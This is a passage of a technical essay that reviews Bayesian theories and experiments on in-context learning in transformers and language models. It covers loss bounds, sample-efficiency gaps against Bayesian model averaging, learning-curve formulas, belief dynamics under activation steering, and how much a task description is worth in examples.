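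Most of the improvement in prediction comes over a short run of examples. If the true task gives each example a probability of 1 and the other candidate tasks give it 1/2, the predictor gives the right continuation a probability of 0.50 at the start, 0.52 after five examples, 0.75 after ten and 0.99 after fifteen. Its total log loss is about 9 bits on the first ten examples and about 1 bit on all later ones.

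The prior also limits the cost of bad choices. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a predictor that chooses an answer at every step and loses between 0 and 1 points each time. Its expected total loss satisfies

√(Bayesian's loss) ≤ √(loss of a predictor that knows the task) + √(2 × ln (1/P(θ*)))

If a Bayesian predictor gives the true task a prior probability of 1/1,000, and a predictor that knew the task would lose 10,000 points, the Bayesian predictor would lose at most about 10,760. This bound doesn't cover bandit problems, where the predictor's choices determine which outcomes it observes.

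### Choosing a task and estimating a number

The 10-bit limit requires the true task to have a positive prior probability. Many tasks involve a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a coin's bias. Under a uniform prior, no single value has a positive probability, so the limit is infinite.

Hutter handles this by counting the prior probability of every value that fits the data about as well as the true one. After n examples, the data typically pin down a parameter to within an amount proportional to 1/√n. With d parameters, the values that still fit well fill a region whose volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). Taking the logarithm gives

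total extra log loss ≈ (d/2) × log n + a constant

The total now keeps growing, but each new example adds only about d/(2n) nats. When Laplace's rule is used to predict a fair coin, the total is about 2.3 bits after 100 tosses, 3.9 after 1,000 and 5.6 after 10,000. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* draws the same contrast for squared error, whose total is finite when the possible tasks form a list and grows with log n when they form a continuous range.

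Recognising a known task can take far fewer examples than learning a new one. A learner who knows that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time needs about seven tosses, on average, to be 99% sure which it is. A learner with a uniform prior needs about 1,600 tosses to estimate a bias of 80% with a typical error of one percentage point, and four times as many to halve that error. Brown and colleagues asked whether GPT-3 recognised tasks or learned them from scratch, and the answer affects how fast its errors should fall as it sees more examples.

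### Error from the model and error from the task

Most prompts call for both kinds of learning, since a model has to work out what sort of task it faces and then fill in the details. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse this for mixtures of regression families, such as linear functions and curves. They split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = average of (model's prediction − posterior mean)² + average posterior variance

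The first part, the Bayes gap, measures how far the model is from the Bayes-optimal predictor. The second part, the posterior variance, is the uncertainty that the examples leave about the function, and no model can avoid it. In the earlier regression example, the posterior for the output at an input of 3 had a mean of 4 and a variance of 1.5, not counting noise. A network that predicted 4.2 would have an expected squared error of 0.04 + 1.5. The two parts add up because the posterior mean is, by definition, right on average.

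Better training can reduce the Bayes gap, but only more examples in the prompt can be expected to reduce the posterior variance. For a simplified transformer that weights all examples equally, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the network learns more features. The second is roughly m/(pN) + 1/N, where m is the number of features, N is the number of training prompts and p is the number of examples in each prompt.

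They also bound the posterior variance. It is at most the worst-case error of the best method for the true family, plus the cost of not yet knowing which family that is. After k examples, this cost is no more than

5B² × [(1 − P)/P × e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) × e^(−Ck)]

P is the prior probability of the true family, T is the number of families, and B is the largest value a function can take. D and C measure how well each example separates the true family from the others. The first term starts 999 times larger when P is 1/1,000 than when P is 1/2, but it still shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The rarity of a family therefore again affects the number of examples needed only through its logarithm.

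The theorem assumes that each example provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong family, however many examples came before. This assumption fails when one family contains another. For example, a fair coin is a special case of a bent coin with unknown bias. After 100 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the odds in favour of the fair coin have grown only eightfold, and after 10,000 they have grown about eightyfold. This uncertainty barely affects the learner's predictions, though, because by then both hypotheses predict almost the same thing.

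In experiments with two task families, a GPT-2-style transformer often needed only about three examples to bring its error close to that of a Bayesian who had been told the family. In a test with three families, the error approached that level more slowly when there was more noise. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model can identify the kind of task, and that longer prompts also test learning within it. They also suggest that language models have so much pretraining data that the Bayes gap is practically zero, leaving only the posterior variance. That assumption is less safe for longer prompts, because the posterior variance shrinks and the gap may not.

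### Transformers and Bayesian model averaging

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how many more examples a transformer needs than a Bayesian learner does. Each task was a curve built from sine and cosine waves. To generate one, they picked a highest frequency m between 1 and 10 at random, drew 2m + 1 coefficients from a normal distribution, and added noise to the outputs. A learner must therefore infer both the curve's highest frequency and its coefficients.

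The Bayesian answer for these tasks is Bayesian model averaging, which fits a ridge regression for each of the ten values of m and averages their predictions, weighted by the posterior probability of each m. The researchers compared it with 12-layer transformers, one trained for each combination of three noise levels and three coefficient sizes. Training prompts had 50 examples, and test prompts had up to 100.

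They chose target errors from the range the transformer reached and, for each target, divided the number of examples the transformer needed by the number model averaging needed. For the easiest 30% of targets, the average ratio was at most 1.1, and the hardest of these took an average of 19 examples. The ratio then rose to about 1.2 at the 70% mark and about 1.45 for the hardest targets. At a ratio of 1.45, a transformer would need 100 examples to match model averaging with 69.

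Model averaging takes a lot of computation, so Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformers with three standard methods that pick a single value of m. With few examples, the transformers did better than all three, because choosing one value from little evidence is risky. At high accuracy, the transformers did worse. For the hardest fifth of targets, they missed the target in about 20% of the set-ups even with three times as many examples as the best of these methods needed.

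The explanation seems to be an error that more examples don't remove. The squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of Bayesian model averaging levelled off after a few examples, while two of the three standard methods kept getting closer to the Bayesian predictions. In this respect, the transformer behaved like an average of the ten regressions with fixed, equal weights. The transformer's total error kept falling, so someone looking only at the learning curve could easily miss the problem.

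A small excess error can require many extra examples. Suppose that the Bayesian's own error after t examples is 1/t, and that a network always adds an excess of 0.002:

| Target error | Examples for the Bayesian | Examples for the network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 334 | 1.67 |
| 0.003 | 334 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 0.002 | 500 | never | – |

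For a target q and an excess ε, the ratio is about q/(q − ε). If the transformers followed this pattern, the excess made up 31% of their reducible error at the hardest targets, where the ratio was 1.45, and 9% where the ratio was 1.1.

Joo and Klabjan prove a more general version. Together, the extra examples must give the network more information about the next output than the excess. Later examples usually add less information than earlier ones, so the number needed rises as the target gets stricter. It can stay constant only if the excess is negligible or later examples are nearly as informative as earlier ones.

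### How far the inefficiency reaches

The paper calls this inefficiency "intrinsic" to in-context learning, but its theorems assume that, after a certain number of examples, the excess error never falls below some fixed level. The theorems would apply equally to a regression program with a small bug that kept its error from falling further. Experiments are needed to find out whether a transformer's excess error has such a lower limit, and how high it is.

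The evidence for a floor comes from small networks and one type of task. Reaching the hardest targets also typically took prompts longer than those used in training, where some loss of accuracy is expected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio had already started to rise at 50 examples. In one set-up, Joo and Klabjan tried networks with two and three times the capacity, and training prompts with 100 and 200 examples. Both changes lowered the excess, but neither made it shrink towards zero as examples were added. Lowering the floor might still be enough for a user with a fixed accuracy target.

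The Qwen3 models tested by Akata and colleagues came close to Gaussian process regression, which suggests that language models do better, but the comparison isn't precise enough to rule out a floor on their excess error. The models' outputs were so noisy that a small persistent excess would hardly show. On functions that vary over short distances, the models even had lower errors than Gaussian process regression after a few examples, although no predictor can beat an exact Bayesian on average under the Bayesian's own prior.

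However, a rough calculation from the results of Chlon and colleagues suggests that a language model can be less efficient than the networks trained on curves. After 256 binary observations, the forecast of Qwen2.5 7B was 0.020 bits from their Bayesian reference. By the formula for continuous parameters, the reference itself loses about 0.003 bits because the coin's bias is still uncertain. If the two losses can be added, the model's forecast is about as good as a Bayesian forecast after 32 observations. Averaging the model's forecasts over many orders of the same data cut the gap to 0.0022 bits, which would raise the equivalent number of observations to about 140. The calculation assumes coins drawn from the reference's prior.

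### Formulas for the learning curve

Another way to test the Bayesian account is to derive the shape of the whole learning curve and fit it to real models. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, assume a fixed list of tasks and treat all the examples in a prompt as equally informative. If task m has prior ρₘ and gives each example probability Pₘ, the probability of the next example after n examples is

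P(next example) = Σ ρₘ × Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘ × Pₘ^(Kn), summed over tasks

When K is 1, this is the posterior predictive. K is a fitted number that lets each example count for more or less than one update.

For example, if the true task has a prior of 1/1,000 and gives each example a probability of 0.8, while all other tasks give it 0.4, then each example doubles the odds in favor of the true task. The predicted probability of the next example is 0.40 at the start, 0.60 after 10 examples and nearly 0.80 after 17. With K at 1/2, reaching the same values would take twice as many examples.

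Arora and colleagues compared their formula with three others that have no Bayesian derivation. They tested the formulas first on small transformers they trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, and then on seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability it had to predict.

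| Formula | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Language models, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula succeeded most clearly at predicting the rest of a GINC curve from its beginning. The priors it recovered were roughly equal, as in the training data, and K was larger when each example was longer. On real language models, most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

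Letting K take any value also makes the test easier to pass. Under Bayes' rule, the starting and final levels of the curve in the example determine how fast it must rise, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. With K free, the formula no longer predicts that speed. Freeing K is reasonable because an example may contain many tokens of evidence while the researchers score only part of it, but the resulting fit is weaker evidence about whether the model updates by the right amount.

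The formula also separates a model's prior for a task from its knowledge of how to do it. Limited fine-tuning of the small transformers on one of the five GINC tasks changed their priors much more than their knowledge. More generally, behaviour that training has suppressed can return if a prompt contains enough examples of it.

### Belief dynamics

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work directly with the odds on a task. Their prompts contain yes-or-no questions answered as a particular persona would answer them. Under ordinary Bayesian updating with equally informative examples, the log odds on the persona would rise by the same amount with each example. The researchers instead use

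log odds after N examples = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α makes later examples count for less. The odds are even when

N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The number of examples needed depends strongly on α. With a prior of one in a thousand and a γ for which the first example doubles the odds, reaching even odds takes 10 examples under Bayes' rule (α = 0) and about 99 under the discounted version with α = 1/2. For a task a thousand times rarer, with a prior of one in a million, these numbers rise to 20 and about 400.

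The same formula covers activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as a change in the prior, so a vector of strength s adds a × s to the log odds, where they estimate the constant a from the data. Steering should then shift the learning curve to the left or right without changing its shape.

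The main tests of the formula used Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that the model rarely adopts by default and up to 128 examples. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and measured numbers of examples needed to reach a 50% probability had a correlation of 0.97. The formula also worked when the model had to classify the tone of financial news using swapped labels.

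These correlations are impressive for a model with four fitted parameters, but the test held out steering strengths rather than prompt lengths, so the model had to predict curves between or near ones it had already fitted. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on one other small language model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The fits also used averages over many prompts, so they don't show that the language model's belief follows the formula within any single prompt.

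α does not come from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian could discount later examples that largely repeated earlier ones, but then the data would determine the discount. Here α describes how the model departs from simple updating, much as the forgetting rates did for coin tosses. It is also consistent with Falck and colleagues' finding that uncertainty shrank too slowly in some models.

### What a description is worth

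Users often describe a task instead of giving examples of it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description as a change to the prior and measure its value by the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount.

Their theory uses linear functions with d inputs. A description points to a particular set of coefficients, and the true coefficients lie around it with a variance of 1/c, so a larger c means a more specific description. With noise of variance 1, the Bayesian's error with the description alone is d/c. Without the description, and with almost no prior knowledge, its error after t examples is d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

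t = c + d + 1

A reliable description with c = 100 of a function with 5 inputs is therefore worth about 106 examples.

A description loses most of its value if there is even a small chance that it is about the wrong task. If it is right with probability p, the best prediction without examples is p times the one the description implies, and most of the squared error comes from the rare large mistakes made when the description is wrong. When little else is known, even a perfectly specific description is worth only about p²d examples, where d is the number of inputs. With p at 0.9 and 5 inputs, that is about 4 examples.

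Examples can restore much of the lost value by showing whether the description fits the task. In an illustration with slightly more prior knowledge, the unreliable description with c = 100 was worth 4.7 examples on its own but 83.5 alongside 100 examples in the prompt. A description that covers only part of the task can also gain value from examples. One that fixed 3 of the 5 coefficients was worth 3.2 examples on its own and 44 alongside 100 examples, which supplied the other two coefficients.

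Small transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on such tasks came close to the Bayesian values. When c = 10, for example, a reliable description was worth 14.3 examples to the network and 16.1 to the Bayesian learner. But a network trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time still discounted them in a test where every description was right, so it got only 60% of their value. It had learned the discount in training, and nothing in the prompt indicated that it should stop applying it.

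The researchers then gave six language models a simpler task, which was to predict the next number in a list. The numbers varied around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60. The description said where the mean was likely to be, for example around 510 with a standard deviation of 10. That is as precise as 36 numbers from the list, so a Bayesian who then sees a single 600 should predict

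(36 × 510 + 600)/37 ≈ 512

Across 200 tasks, this description helped the Bayesian predictor as much as 34.6 examples would. Without written reasoning, no model gained even a third of that benefit. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost exactly as the Bayesian predictor did. When the researchers understated the precision of the same descriptions, GPT-6 Sol, Opus and Gemma correctly relied on them less, so these models were using the stated precision and not just copying a good guess.

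Reasoning also helped when the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong. For the Bayesian, this chance of error lowered the description's value to 5.0 examples, and almost all of that value depended on noticing when the numbers contradicted the description. GPT-6 Sol and Opus matched this value with reasoning, but the description was worth only about 1 example to them without reasoning.

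The results with reasoning show that these models can compute a weighted average when the prompt supplies the weights, but most real instructions don't state how precise or reliable they are. Without a description, Qwen3.5 9B stopped improving after about 32 examples even with reasoning, which is a case of the persistent error that Joo and Klabjan describe.

### The data behind a few examples

A model that learns from 20 examples in its prompt has usually trained on a very large number of related ones. Joo and Klabjan trained their transformers on 64 prompts at each of a million steps, 64 million in all, and tested each network on the same kind of curves it had trained on. The few examples in the prompt only had to narrow down the possibilities the network had already learned in training.

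No prior lets a learner identify every possible task from only a few examples. Prior probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 distinct tasks can have a prior of 1/1,000 or more. If training raises the prior of some tasks, it must lower the prior of others, and those will need more evidence.

Hutter discusses the most general prior available, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives some probability to every task that a computer program can describe, and more to tasks with shorter programs. If the shortest program for a task is 100 bits long, the task's prior probability is roughly 2^(−100) and the total extra log loss is at most about 100 bits. But no computer can calculate this prior exactly, and ten short examples may not contain 100 bits of evidence.

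Developers can fit a model's prior to a task better by training the model on similar tasks. Akata and colleagues did this with functions from a smooth Gaussian process. Both supervised fine-tuning and training on rewards made the model's predictions much more probable under that process. Training on rewards showed some sign of generalizing better to other kinds of function.
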